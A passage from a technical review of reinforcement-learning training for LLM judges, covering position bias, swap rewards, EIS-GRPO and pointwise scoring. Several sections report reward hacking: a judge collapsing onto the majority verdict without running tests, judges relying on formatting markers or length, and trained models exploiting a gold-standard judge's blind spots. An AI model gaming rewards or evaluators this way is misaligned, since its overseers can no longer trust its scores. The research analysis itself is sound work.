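For each training pair, MJ1 samples 32 outputs and makes a swapped copy of each, which gives a group of 64. An output's advantage is its reward minus the group mean, without division by the standard deviation. Because the group contains both orders, position bias creates differences in reward within it. Suppose the judge always prefers the first answer, and the better answer comes first in the original order. All 32 originals are then right and all 32 copies are wrong. If each copy earns its own correctness reward and every output is formatted correctly, the originals earn 1.2 and the copies 0.2. The mean is 0.7, so the advantages are +0.5 and −0.5. If each order had its own group, all the rewards within a group would be equal and every advantage would be zero. J4R also pools the orders, but without a swap reward.

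MJ1 skips a group if none of the 32 original outputs is right. Kumar and colleagues introduced this rule to keep the judge from learning only to satisfy the format term. But the rule depends only on the originals. If the judge always prefers the first answer and the better one comes second, all the originals are wrong and MJ1 skips the pair, even though every swapped copy would have been right. For a judge with an extreme bias, this would discard about half the pairs, including many that could have helped to correct the bias.

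### The evidence from MJ1

The trained judge scored 77.0% on Multimodal RewardBench 2, a benchmark with 4,000 pairs, and outperformed Gemini 3 Pro there. How much of this comes from the consistency reward is unknown, because Kumar and colleagues did not train a version without it. Their ablation concerns the prompt. On 500 pairs from each of two subtasks, they compared the five-stage format with open-ended reasoning in the untrained model:

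| Prompt for the untrained model | Image editing | Multimodal reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Open-ended reasoning | 62.4 | 53.4 |
| Five stages | 66.2 | 55.1 |

If the two measurements are independent, the gains of 3.8 and 1.7 points each have a standard error of about 3 points, so even the benefit of the prompt is uncertain.

The direct evidence on position bias comes from counting verdicts during training. Before the consistency reward was added, the judge chose response A about twice as often as response B, although the labels were balanced. Afterwards, it chose them nearly equally often. With balanced labels, a two-to-one ratio means that *p* exceeds *q* by about 33 percentage points on average, which is a serious bias. An even ratio shows that the average difference is close to zero, but not that individual verdicts are stable. A judge that always chose the first answer on half the pairs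 and the second on the other half would also produce an even count, yet its verdict would flip on every pair when the order was swapped. A flip rate from complete runs in both orders would show how stable the verdicts are, but Kumar and colleagues don't report one for the trained judge.

Kumar and colleagues tested whether consistency depends on looking at the images. The untrained model was most consistent with the real images, less so with a blank grey square, and least of all with images from other pairs. They argue that the model describes a wrong image accurately, but the description contradicts the answers' claims, so the verdict becomes unstable. These results support a link between consistency and the images, but only in an untrained model. A judge trained with reinforcement learning might still learn to be consistent without using the images, a possibility they acknowledge and call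 "consistency theater". They point out that the reward can't encourage a judge to use the images on pairs that it can decide from the text alone.

### The extra computation

In J1, training on both orders takes ten rollouts per pair instead of five. The swap reward then needs no further text from the judge, since the program only compares existing verdicts. MJ1 doubles its group from 32 outputs to 64, but the copies repeat only two of the five stages. If those stages make up 40% of an output, the judge writes about 40% more text. It also has to reread the prompt with the images in the new order. The update covers up to twice as many outputs, although the program drops those whose advantage is within 0.01 of zero. Kumar and colleagues don't report measurements of the added computation.

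A developer might avoid some of the second evaluations by predicting which pairs need them. In *Will the Judge Flip?*, a linear probe (a simple classifier that reads a model's internal activations) predicted flips on new pairs for all four judges, using only activations from the first order. A training program could run the second order only for pairs with a high predicted risk of flipping and use the correctness reward for the rest. However, the study did not test this during training, and a probe fitted to one version of a judge might become unreliable as training changes the judge.

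## Reducing position bias without a swap reward

To reduce position bias, a developer can keep the plain correctness reward without adding a term for consistency. The developer can instead change the order of the answers in the training data, change which rollouts GRPO compares with each other, or show the judge only one answer at a time.

### Randomising the order

The simplest measure is to put the better answer first in about half of the training pairs. If it came first in 60% of them, a judge that always chose the first answer would earn an average reward of 0.6, more than a judge that read the answers but was right only 55% of the time. With an even split, always choosing the first answer earns 0.5 on average, the same as guessing at random. Randomizing the order of each pair is accurate enough, since with 10,000 pairs the share is typically within about half a percentage point of 50%.

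With an even split, favouring a position no longer raises the judge's expected reward, but it doesn't always lower it either. Suppose, as in the earlier example, that a preference for the first position shifts the judge's log-odds by 2. The table compares the expected rewards with and without this bias on three kinds of pair, averaged over the two orders.

| Type of pair | Correctness reward, no bias | Correctness reward, biased | Swap reward, no bias | Swap reward, biased |
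|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge is usually right | 0.73 | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.26 |
| Judge can't tell the answers apart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.10 |
| Judge is usually wrong | 0.27 | 0.39 | 0.07 | 0.03 |

Under the correctness reward, position bias lowers the judge's expected reward only on pairs that it would otherwise get right. The bias makes no difference to expected reward on pairs the judge can't decide, and raises it on pairs that mislead the judge, because some wrong verdicts are replaced with ones that happen to be correct. The swap reward discourages the bias on all three kinds of pair. A judge trained on randomly ordered pairs without the swap reward may therefore become less biased on easy pairs while still choosing by position on hard ones. J1's 8-billion-parameter judge, trained on one random order per pair, still changed its verdict when the order was swapped on more than a third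 of the pairs in PPE's correctness part.

In *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Rubric-ARM, a pair of models with 8 billion parameters each. One model writes evaluation criteria for a question, and the other, the judge, applies them to two answers. They trained the judge with a correctness reward plus a format reward, and shuffled the order of the answers. They report that shuffling greatly reduces position bias. This is plausible if the correct answer would otherwise always be in the same position, since the judge could then earn the full correctness reward by always choosing that position.

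### Comparing both orders in one group

Xu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *J4R*, change how GRPO computes the advantage. They call their method Equivalent Initial State GRPO, or EIS-GRPO, because it treats the two orders of a pair as equivalent starting points. For each preference pair, training proceeds as follows:

1. The program builds two prompts, one with the better answer first and one with it second.
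2. The judge produces 16 rollouts for each prompt, 32 in total.
3. Each rollout earns 1 if its verdict is correct for its own order and 0 if it is wrong. It also earns 0.5 for the correct format or loses 0.5 for an incorrect one.
4. The program compares each rollout with the 16 from the same order, then with all 32, and adds the two advantages.
5. The update changes each rollout's probability given the prompt that produced it. "The first answer is better" is thus reinforced only in the order where it is true.

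For a rollout with reward *R*, the advantage is

Â = (R − mean_all) / std_all + (R − mean_order) / std_order

Suppose every rollout has the correct format, and the judge is right in 12 of 16 rollouts when the better answer comes first but in only 4 of 16 when it comes second.

| Rollouts | Own order only | Both orders pooled | EIS-GRPO (sum) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better answer first, 12 correct | +0.58 | +1.00 | +1.58 |
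| Better answer first, 4 wrong | −1.73 | −1.00 | −2.73 |
| Better answer second, 4 correct | +1.73 | +1.00 | +2.73 |
| Better answer second, 12 wrong | −0.58 | −1.00 | −1.58 |

Unlike the swap reward, this method bases a rollout's reward only on its own verdict. A correct verdict in one order earns its point even if the judge is wrong in the other order. The other order affects only the average and spread that the program compares that point with. The method needs no additional rollouts because it splits the same 32 between the two orders.

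Mathematically, the pooled comparison seems to have a weaker effect than Xu, Zhou and colleagues claim. They argue that it teaches the judge to treat the two orders as equivalent. In the example, pooling raises the advantage of every rollout with the better answer first and lowers that of every rollout with it second. A uniform shift within each order has no effect on average, because a judge can't make every possible response to a prompt more likely. On average, the judge therefore learns only from the difference in reward between correct and wrong verdicts within each order, divided by the pooled standard deviation.

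If the judge is right with probability *p* in one order and *q* in the other, and *m* is the average of the two, the average update in the first order is therefore roughly the gradient of *p* multiplied by

1/√(p(1 − p)) + 1/√(m(1 − m))

This holds for large groups, ignoring the format reward, clipping and the adjustment for output length. With *p* = 0.9 and *q* = 0.5, separate groups would give improvement in the easier order 67% more weight than improvement in the harder one. EIS-GRPO reduces the difference to 32%. Before normalisation, the swap reward gives improvement in the harder order 80% more weight. So EIS-GRPO shifts some weight to the harder order in this case, but on average it still rewards accuracy rather than consistency.

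### J4R's ablation

The training set has about 10,000 pairs, each with a correct and an incorrect answer to a maths or reading-comprehension question. The main judge starts from CompassJudger-7B, an open model already trained to evaluate answers. Xu, Zhou and colleagues compared EIS-GRPO with four other ways of using the same pairs. They tested the resulting judges on JudgeBench and on their own ReasoningJudgeBench, which has 1,483 pairs. To make the ReasoningJudgeBench pairs harder, they matched the lengths of the correct and incorrect answers as closely as possible. The flip rates below are 100% minus the published consistency.

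| Training | JudgeBench, right in both orders | JudgeBench, flip rate | ReasoningJudgeBench, right in both orders | ReasoningJudgeBench, flip rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (CompassJudger-7B) | 49.1 | 31.1 | 37.7 | 31.4 |
| One order per pair, balanced, 32 rollouts | 52.0 | 26.6 | 41.3 | 24.5 |
| Both orders, separate groups of 16 | 51.1 | 24.0 | 38.8 | 28.4 |
| Both orders, separate groups of 32, twice the training steps | 51.7 | 22.3 | 42.0 | 22.0 |
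| Both orders, pooled advantage only | 49.1 | 30.6 | 38.0 | 31.4 |
| EIS-GRPO | 56.9 | 18.9 | 45.0 | 19.5 |

The closest comparison for EIS-GRPO is with separate groups of 16, which use the same pairs, orders and number of rollouts. EIS-GRPO judged more pairs correctly in both orders, by 5.7 percentage points on JudgeBench and 6.2 on ReasoningJudgeBench. If the measurements are independent, the standard errors of these differences are about 3.8 and 1.8 points, so only the ReasoningJudgeBench gain is unlikely to be explained by chance variation in the test pairs. Compared with the best alternative on each benchmark, the gains are 4.9 and 3.0 points, both less than twice their standard errors.

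Balancing the order helped too. It reduced flips by 4.6 points on JudgeBench and 6.9 on ReasoningJudgeBench without showing the judge any pair twice.

EIS-GRPO mostly improved the judge's consistency rather than its accuracy in a single order. On ReasoningJudgeBench, the judge's verdict changed with the order of the responses on 177 fewer pairs than before training. It judged 109 more pairs correctly in both orders, but also 68 more incorrectly in both. If every pair with inconsistent verdicts is judged correctly in one order, average single-order accuracy rose only from 53.4% to 54.8%. J1's swap reward had a similar effect on PPE, where many pairs that had received inconsistent verdicts were also judged incorrectly in both orders after training.

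Training with the pooled advantage alone barely changed the judge. Xu, Zhou and colleagues attribute this to the pooled advantage giving too little credit to rare successes in the harder order. In the earlier example, those four correct verdicts get +1.00 instead of +1.73. Noise may also contribute. The uniform shift cancels on average, but in any single step it reinforces most of what the judge wrote in the easier order, including poor reasoning, and discourages most of what it wrote in the harder one.

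It is less clear why adding the pooled term to the separate one helps so much. The sum is roughly twice as large as either part, which may act like a higher learning rate, depending on the optimiser. A run with the separate advantages doubled would test this, but the ablation doesn't include one.

With 16, 24, 32 and 64 rollouts per pair, EIS-GRPO was right in both orders on 40.9%, 40.7%, 45.0% and 44.7% of ReasoningJudgeBench. Xu, Zhou and colleagues attribute the jump between 24 and 32 to a stronger contrast between the two orders. But going from 16 to 24 or from 32 to 64 did not improve the score, so some of the jump might also come from variation between training runs. At 16 or 24 rollouts, EIS-GRPO was no better than balanced single-order training with 32.

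Training only on maths and reading comprehension also made the judge worse at some other tasks. Its score fell from 83.3 to 77.8 on HHH, a test of helpfulness and safety, and from 70.0 to 67.7 on long-form question answering. A second J4R judge, which started from the weaker Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, improved on both.

### Scoring each answer alone

A pointwise judge can't favour a position because it sees only one answer at a time, but training one normally requires a reference score for every answer. Whitehouse and colleagues avoid this by splitting each preference pair into two prompts, one per answer, which the judge scores in separate runs. Both runs receive a reward of 1 if the better answer has the higher score, and 0 otherwise.

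This reward gives a less precise signal than a pairwise one, because the reward for scoring one answer depends on the score the other answer gets in a separate run. A sensible 7 for a good answer gets no reward if the judge gives the bad answer an 8. Like DeepSeek-GRM's reward, this one ignores how far apart the scores are, so the judge learns to rank answers but not to score them on an absolute scale.

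Whitehouse and colleagues trained separate pairwise and pointwise judges with 70 and 32 billion parameters. They also trained a 32-billion-parameter multitask judge on both tasks. The table gives results on the correctness part of PPE. The last column counts half of the pointwise judge's ties as correct, as if they were broken at random.

| Judge | Pairwise, average of the two orders | Pairwise, right in both orders | Pairwise, flip rate | Pointwise, right | Pointwise, ties | Pointwise, ties broken by coin |
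|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70 billion | 72.6 | 61.2 | 21.9 | 65.0 | 13.7 | 71.9 |
| 32 billion | 74.4 | 65.2 | 14.5 | 69.3 | 13.0 | 75.8 |
| 32 billion, multitask | 76.5 | 67.0 | 17.0 | 70.6 | 10.5 | 75.9 |

The pointwise judge has higher position-consistent accuracy in every row, by 3.6 to 4.1 points. Much of this advantage comes from the measure, which counts both flips and ties as errors, because the pairwise judges flip more often than the pointwise ones tie. When ties are broken at random, the 70-billion-parameter pointwise judge falls slightly below the pairwise judge's single-order accuracy. The pointwise version is 1.4 points ahead at 32 billion parameters and about 0.7 points behind for the multitask judge.

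The two kinds of judge also differ in how often they are right when they reach a decision. At 70 billion parameters, the pairwise judge gives the same verdict in both orders on 78.1% of pairs, and about 78% of those verdicts are right. The pointwise judge gives the two answers different scores on 86.3% of pairs but is right on only about 75% of those. A developer who wants to discard uncertain pairs might prefer the pairwise judge at this size, but at 32 billion parameters the separately trained pointwise judge is more reliable.

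Multitask training raised pairwise accuracy from 74.4% to 76.5% and pointwise accuracy from 69.3% to 70.6%. However, the pairwise flip rate also rose, from 14.5% to 17.0%, so practice at scoring answers separately evidently didn't make the judge less sensitive to order when it saw them together. Pairwise accuracy improved because the share of pairs that the judge got wrong in both orders fell from 20.3% to 16.0%.

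Ties are easier to remove than flips, because a developer can run the pointwise judge several times and average its scores. Averaging 32 scores per answer raised the 70-billion-parameter judge from 65.0% to 74.8%. Breaking ties at random would have raised it less, which suggests that many tied answers differ in the judge's average score. However, the five subset results for this experiment average 77.8%, so one of the figures is probably a misprint. A majority vote over 32 pairwise verdicts, with the answers in a single order, brought a smaller gain, from 72.9% to 73.7%, because repeating a prompt can't cancel a preference for a position.

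Pointwise judges also need fewer runs when there are many candidates. Ranking five answers takes five pointwise runs, whereas comparing every pair in both orders takes 20.

### Judges trained with no special treatment of order

JudgeLRM's reward has no term for giving the same verdict when the two answers are swapped. Chen, Hu and colleagues tested the judge's position bias by swapping the answers in a test set labelled by GPT-4. They report that JudgeLRM was substantially more consistent than both the model it was trained from and JudgeLM, an earlier judge trained by supervised fine-tuning. Its bias towards the first answer was much lower, while its bias towards the second was about the same. Training for better verdicts can therefore reduce position bias, at least on pairs like those in the training data, since the test pairs came from the same collection.

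The improvement doesn't seem to carry over to harder pairs. Xu, Zhou and colleagues tested JudgeLRM and several RM-R1 judges that start from DeepSeek's distilled reasoning models on ReasoningJudgeBench, showing the answers in each pair in both orders. The last column shows the share of pairs judged consistently but incorrectly, calculated as the published consistency minus position-consistent accuracy.

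| Judge | Flip rate | Right in both orders | Consistent but not correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, untrained | 42.2 | 30.2 | 27.6 |
| JudgeLRM, 7 billion | 45.7 | 11.9 | 42.4 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion | 51.9 | 15.1 | 33.0 |
| RM-R1, 14 billion | 34.5 | 43.7 | 21.8 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | 33.6 | 46.4 | 20.0 |
| J4R from Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 26.4 | 41.6 | 32.0 |
| J4R from CompassJudger-7B | 19.0 | 45.0 | 35.9 |

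JudgeLRM flips more often than the Qwen model it was trained from, which is also the starting model for the first J4R judge in the table. This comparison is unreliable because JudgeLRM and the smallest RM-R1 judge both had systematic problems with their output format. JudgeLRM can also give equal scores. Unreadable outputs and repeated ties may explain why it was consistent without being correct on 42.4% of pairs, far more than guessing would produce.

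The larger RM-R1 judges had no such problem, yet they still changed their verdict on about a third of the pairs. Even so, the 32-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge was right in both orders about as often as the CompassJudger-based J4R judge, which has less than a quarter as many parameters. Despite its position bias, a large judge that has learned to evaluate well can thus match the position-consistent accuracy of a small one trained to ignore order. The RM-R1 judge may also be better in one respect, because it was wrong in both orders far less often. If every changed verdict was right in one order, its average single-order accuracy is about 63%, compared with 55% for J4R.

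Xu, Zhou and colleagues see flips as a sign of guessing. Across 11 judges, they found much lower consistency on JudgeBench than on three sets of easier, non-reasoning pairs. Difficulty probably increases flips because a judge that can't decide may guess at random or fall back on a preferred position. The flip rate alone doesn't distinguish between these, but comparing how often a judge picks each position would help.

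### Correcting for order when using the judge

Developers can also deal with the remaining bias after training, by running the judge in both orders. When Rubric-ARM supplies rewards for training another model, it compares each new answer with a reference answer twice, once in each order. Xu, Liu and colleagues set the reward to

R = ½ × (1 if the new answer wins when shown first + 1 if it wins when shown second)

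An answer that wins in both orders earns 1, and one that loses in both earns 0. If the judge picks the same position both times, the answer earns ½ whatever its quality. A judge that always picks the first answer would therefore give every new answer the same reward, and the model in training would learn nothing from it, including its position bias.

When a training method needs preference pairs instead of rewards, Xu, Liu and colleagues keep only the pairs on which Rubric-ARM gives the same verdict in both answer orders. If the judge reverses its verdict more often on hard pairs, this filter discards a larger share of them than of easy pairs. Rubric-ARM's judge learned from shuffled answers, but they still run it in both orders, so shuffling during training evidently didn't make the second run unnecessary.

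## How a judge can earn reward without judging

Most of the rewards described so far depend only on the judge's verdicts, so a rule that happens to produce the right verdict earns as much as a careful evaluation. The table below shows what three rules that ignore quality earn on average. In the table, *s* is the share of pairs in which the longer answer is labeled "better", and the two answers in a pair always differ in length.

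| Rule | Correctness, better answer always first | Correctness, random order | Swap reward | Agreement-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always name the first answer | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Toss a coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0.5 |
| Always name the longer answer | *s* | *s* | *s* | 1 |

A judge that always names the first answer is right only when the better answer comes first. Swapping the order changes its pick, so it earns 0 from both the swap reward and the agreement-only reward. A judge that tosses a coin for each order is right both times in a quarter of cases and wrong both times in another quarter, so it picks the same answer twice in half of all cases. The length rule always picks the same answer in both orders, and it is right in both on a share *s* of the pairs.

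Randomising the order removes the advantage of a position rule, and the swap reward makes such a rule earn less than guessing. But neither measure lowers the reward for the length rule. If 80% of the labels favour the longer answer, the rule earns 0.8 under both the correctness reward and the swap reward. Nor does either measure lower the reward for any other rule based on the content of the answers.

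### Consistent rules that have nothing to do with quality

As noted earlier, a judge that can't tell the answers apart can earn more from the swap reward by following a content rule than by guessing. Suppose this judge names the longer answer with probability *L* in either order. It is right twice with probability *L*² if the longer answer is better and (1 − *L*)² if the shorter one is, so its expected swap reward is

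sL² + (1 − s)(1 − L)²

If half the labels favour length, length provides no information about quality, and the rewards are as follows:

| Chance of naming the longer answer | Correctness reward | Swap reward | Agreement-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 70% | 0.50 | 0.29 | 0.58 |
| 90% | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.82 |
| 100% | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.00 |

The figures are the same for a judge that leans towards the shorter answer, so a small lean in either direction tends to grow under the swap reward. A judge that always chose the answer that came first alphabetically would earn about 0.5, twice as much as one that flipped a coin.

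A competent judge earns more than the alphabetical rule only if it is right in both orders on more than half the pairs. After training with the swap reward, J1's 8-billion-parameter judge was right in both orders on 43.9% of PPE's correctness pairs, so the alphabetical rule would probably have scored higher there. The training pairs may have been easier, though. GRPO also can't teach the judge a rule it never tries, because it only reinforces what appears in the rollouts.

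The agreement-only reward has the same weakness in a stronger form, because a useless rule can earn the maximum. *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth* (2025) proves a related result for models trained to answer questions without labels. If the reward is 1 for matching the most common answer among the model's own samples, training converges on the answer that was most likely at the start, even if it is wrong. A judge that calls every pair a tie would also earn the full agreement-only reward if ties count as agreement. Correctness and swap rewards are zero for ties when every label marks one answer as better.

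### The marker in the Skywork data

In about 30% of the pairs in the Skywork preference data, a judge could identify the accepted answer by looking for a formatting marker that opens a speaker's turn in a chat. The rejected answer in each of these pairs contained the marker and the accepted answer did not. The pairs came from one source and mostly concerned maths and code. Chen and colleagues removed them before training RM-R1.

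The developers of the collection had filtered much of their data for quality. According to *Skywork-Reward* (2024), they chose synthetic pairs by the average score that an existing reward model gave to the two answers, keeping the top 30% of maths and coding examples and the top 10% of the rest. But an average over both answers doesn't measure how the accepted answer differs from the rejected one, so this kind of filter can't reveal a shortcut.

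No reward based on verdicts could have revealed this shortcut either. On the affected pairs, a judge that checks the maths correctly and one that looks for the marker both name the accepted answer, in both orders, because the marker moves with its answer. Since the reward depends only on the verdicts and the label, both judges must get the same reward. A penalty for wrong verdicts doesn't help, because neither judge gives a wrong verdict on these pairs.

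The reward on the whole collection also doesn't show whether a judge evaluates the pairs or relies on the marker. Suppose one judge evaluates every pair and is right on 79% of them. Another uses the marker to get the 30% of pairs that contain it right, and is right on 70% of the rest. The second judge also earns 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.79 under the correctness reward, but its accuracy would fall to about 70% on new data without the marker.

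GRPO would not correct the problem later. Once every rollout on an affected maths or code pair rejects the marked answer, they all receive the same reward, so the judge would learn nothing more from that pair and would keep the shortcut.

Chen and colleagues also noticed that the accepted answers from this source were typically single replies, while the rejected ones contained several turns of conversation. Even with the marker deleted, a judge could have learned to count turns. They excluded the whole source, which removed both shortcuts.

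Developers can look for some shortcuts before training by counting simple features. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026), which studies conventional reward models, measures style this way by counting characters, paragraph breaks, exclamation marks and bold-text markers. For each feature, a developer could calculate how often the accepted answer has more of it than the rejected one. A share far from one half would be a warning but not proof of a fault, since a longer answer may be better because it is more complete. Counting also finds only the features that someone thinks to count.

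### Collapse onto one verdict

The table of rules shows only what a judge could learn to do. *Beyond the Verdict* reports the clearest observation of a collapse during training. Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 35-billion-parameter model to decide whether a single solution to a programming-contest problem is correct, rather than to compare two solutions. The judge can write and run its own tests before it answers.

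In a diagnostic run, Deng and colleagues rewarded only the verdict. About 85% of the training programs were incorrect, so a judge that rejected everything would earn an average reward of about 0.85 without running any tests. The training reward rose, but accuracy on separate validation programs stayed between 56% and 58%. The average number of tool calls per rollout fell from 4.9 to less than one, and the share of rollouts with no tool calls rose from 45% to more than 70%. Deng and colleagues conclude that the judge was guessing the majority verdict. They don't report how often it rejected programs in this run, but the fall in testing supports their explanation.

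They solved this by requiring evidence for rejections. In the final reward, a correct rejection earns only 0.05 by itself. The judge earns another 0.15 for a test input that runs and is legal, 0.75 if that input makes the program fail, and 0.05 for naming the right type of failure. A correct acceptance earns 1 without evidence, because no single test can prove that a program works. Rejecting everything without evidence now earns about 0.04 on average, and accepting everything earns 0.15. With this reward, average accuracy on a separate benchmark rose from 71.4% before training to 87.4%. Two thirds of the programs in that benchmark are incorrect, so rejecting every program would score only about 67%.

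Deng and colleagues also tried subtracting 0.5 from the reward when the judge wrongly accepted a program. This made the judge more reluctant to accept programs. On the harder problems, it accepted only 62.9% of the correct programs, down from 76.7%, while the share of its acceptances that were right rose from 77.8% to 81.0%. They left the penalty out of the final version.

If the better answer came first in 85% of pairs, a pairwise judge could earn reward by always choosing the first answer, just as a judge of programs can by always answering "incorrect" when 85% of them are. Randomising the order prevents this. None of the pairwise judges described so far is reported to have collapsed completely onto one position. The nearest case is MJ1, which chose the first answer about twice as often as the second before its consistency reward was added to training. Extreme scores are better documented.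 Think-J's judges produced them when the margin reward had no limit.

Similar collapses occur in related tasks. *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions* (2025) reports GRPO runs in which a model that predicted people's choices between gambles collapsed to a default prediction. The attempted fixes included other reward formulas and a bonus for varied predictions. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes an "always-yes collapse" in models that check their own answers against a list of requirements, where a model can raise its reward by approving more answers instead of improving them. A judge trained on fixed labels can't raise its reward this way, because its approval doesn't determine its reward.

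### Tests of length and style bias

RM-Bench tests for content shortcuts more directly. It pairs correct and incorrect answers written in several styles, from plain to elaborate. In the hard setting, the correct answer has the plainer style (*BiasReducer*, 2026). In the easy setting, it has the more elaborate one. A judge that always chose the more elaborate answer would score 100% on the easy pairs and 0% on the hard ones.

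The gap between the two scores gives a rough estimate of how much a judge relies on style. Suppose it decides a share *w* of pairs by style alone and judges the rest by content with accuracy *a*. Its scores are then

easy = w + (1 − w)a and hard = (1 − w)a

The gap equals *w*, and dividing the hard score by 1 − *w* gives *a*. The last two columns below apply this to Chen and colleagues' published scores, except in the last row, which uses scores from *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025).

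| Model | Easy | Hard | Gap, or share decided by style | Implied accuracy on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JudgeLRM, 7 billion | 73.2 | 54.8 | 18.4 | 67 |
| RM-R1, 7 billion | 79.2 | 59.7 | 19.5 | 74 |
| RM-R1, 32 billion | 86.3 | 70.4 | 15.9 | 84 |
| GPT-4o, without training as a judge | 83.4 | 58.7 | 24.7 | 78 |
| INF-ORM, conventional, 70 billion | 91.8 | 44.8 | 47.0 | 85 |
| Skywork-Reward, conventional, 8 billion | 89.0 | 46.6 | 42.4 | 81 |
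| Skywork-Reward-V2, conventional, 8 billion | 97.0 | 86.5 | 10.5 | 97 |

The two RM-R1 judges are based on ordinary chat models. By this estimate, the 32-billion-parameter judge evaluates content about as well as INF-ORM but decides far fewer pairs by style. The older conventional models score below 50% on the hard pairs, so they rate an elaborate wrong answer above a plain right one more than half the time.

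Reinforcement learning can't be credited with the whole difference. Skywork-Reward-V2 writes no reasoning, yet its gap is smaller than those of the three judges in the table that were trained with reinforcement learning. *Skywork-Reward-V2* emphasises the quality of its preference data, which may explain much of the improvement. The starting model matters too, since the 7-billion-parameter RM-R1 judge built on a distilled reasoning model has a gap of only 7.8 points. The published scores don't include easy and hard results for the RM-R1 judges before reinforcement learning, so it is unclear whether that stage reduced or increased their reliance on style.

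A judge can wrongly favour longer or shorter answers. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested conventional reward models on maths questions, using wrong answers of about 184 words, right answers of about 171, and padded versions of the right answers of about 477. An older model gave higher scores to the padded answers, while newer models can overcorrect and penalise them. Training data that always favours short answers would only teach the judge a different shortcut.

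Zhou and colleagues measured bias sensitivity and found that other superficial features also affect judges trained with reinforcement learning. Besides position and tone, their benchmark, JudgeBiasBench, covers features such as length and appeals to authority.

Reasoning ability alone is not a sufficient defence. *Assessing Judging Bias in Large Reasoning Models* (Wang, Lou and colleagues, 2025) tested models that had learned to reason but had not been trained specifically as judges. When a prompt falsely claimed that most people preferred the wrong answer, DeepSeek-R1's accuracy fell by an average of 20.5 points across four preference datasets. The paper concludes that reasoning models are no more robust than others on such data. However, DeepSeek-V3, the non-reasoning model from the same family, lost 32.5 points, so reasoning may have helped somewhat. GPT-4o lost only 7 points, which suggests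 that other differences between models matter more.

### Using trained judges to train other models

When a judge supplies rewards, the model in training can learn to satisfy the judge without giving better answers. Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, studied this in a controlled experiment published in March 2026. They treated gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, as the "gold-standard" judge whose opinion counts as the truth. The experiment had three stages:

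1. The gold-standard judge scored about 164,000 answers from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its scores.
2. These trained judges supplied rewards for three other models with 4 to 8 billion parameters.
3. The gold-standard judge scored the resulting models on 1,000 new prompts.

Some of the trained judges gave a score directly, after supervised fine-tuning. Others reasoned first. They learned to imitate the gold-standard judge's reasoning and then trained with GRPO. If *s* is the gold-standard score and *ŝ* the trained judge's score, the reward was

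R = 1 − (ŝ − s)²/81

or −1 if the output contained no valid score. This is a closeness reward, and a constant score earns a surprising amount of it. If the gold-standard scores had an average of 6 and a standard deviation of 2, a judge that always wrote 6 would earn 1 − 4/81, or about 0.95. The trained judges did not do this, since they agreed closely with the gold-standard judge. However, Liu and colleagues found that the GRPO stage mainly improved the format. Before it, 5–10% of outputs were malformed, and afterwards fewer than 1% were.

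Agreement with the gold-standard judge was a poor guide to how useful a judge was in training. Agreement is measured here by Krippendorff's alpha, where 100 means perfect agreement and 0 means chance-level agreement.

| Trained judge | Agreement | Gold-standard scores of the models it trained |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning, 14 billion | 87.8 | Fell late in training |
| No reasoning, 14 billion, with written criteria | 89.7 | Similar decline |
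| Reasoning, 8 billion, GRPO only | 86.0 | Similar decline |
| Reasoning, 4 billion, imitation and GRPO | 85.9 | Kept rising |
| Reasoning, 8 billion, imitation and GRPO | 89.3 | Kept rising |

In every row, the models eventually received very high scores from the judge that trained them. With non-reasoning judges, those scores stopped matching the gold-standard judge's assessment. Using a larger non-reasoning judge delayed this mismatch, but neither that nor a KL penalty prevented it. Judges that learned from long reasoning produced stronger models than those that learned from brief reasoning.

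The rising scores in the last two rows were also misleading. When Liu and colleagues read the outputs of one model with very high scores, they found that it had learned to exploit weaknesses in the gold-standard judge instead of answering well. Changing the judge's instructions did not solve the problem. The same model also scored very well on a public benchmark judged by GPT-4.1, so the weakness was not specific to one judge.

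The experiment's design may partly explain why the reasoning judges seemed better. They had learned from the gold-standard judge's reasoning, and that same judge then evaluated the models trained with them. A judge that copies its teacher's reasoning may well copy its blind spots too, and then answers that mislead one will tend to mislead the other. The judges trained with GRPO alone had less opportunity to copy those blind spots, so their models' lower scores don't necessarily mean that those models gave worse answers.

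A smaller experiment with pairwise judges showed the same pattern. The non-reasoning judge matched the gold-standard verdict on 90.0% of pairs and the reasoning judge on 94.8%. Only the model trained with the reasoning judge scored well with the gold-standard judge, again by exploiting the judges' weaknesses. Position bias alone could not have produced this result, because a preference for one position does not depend on the answer's content.

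## Rewarding the reasoning as well as the verdict

A faulty argument can reach the right verdict about half the time, even when every label is correct and the answers appear in random order. A correctness reward then reinforces the whole argument, including its errors.

In an invented example, a user asks how many days the year 1900 had. Answer A gives 365, answer B gives 366, and the label correctly favours A. One rollout claims that 1900 isn't divisible by four, concludes that it wasn't a leap year, and picks A. The claim is false, since 4 × 475 = 1900. The year wasn't a leap year because century years must also be divisible by 400. The rollout still earns a reward of 1 for its correct verdict. If five of the seven verdicts in its group are right, the whole text, including the false claim, gets an advantage of +0.63.

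Suppose 60% of a judge's evaluations are sound and reach the right verdict 95% of the time, while the other 40% are faulty and reach it half the time. The judge is then right on 77% of pairs, and 26% of its correct verdicts (0.20/0.77) come from faulty reasoning. On a maths problem where faulty reasoning reaches the right number only 1% of the time, the figure would be 0.7%.

The correctness reward still favours sound reasoning in this example, because sound evaluations are right more often. In a large group, their average advantage is +0.43, compared with −0.64 for faulty ones. The difference disappears when a shortcut, such as judging by length, is right as often as careful reasoning.

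### How often correct verdicts have wrong reasons

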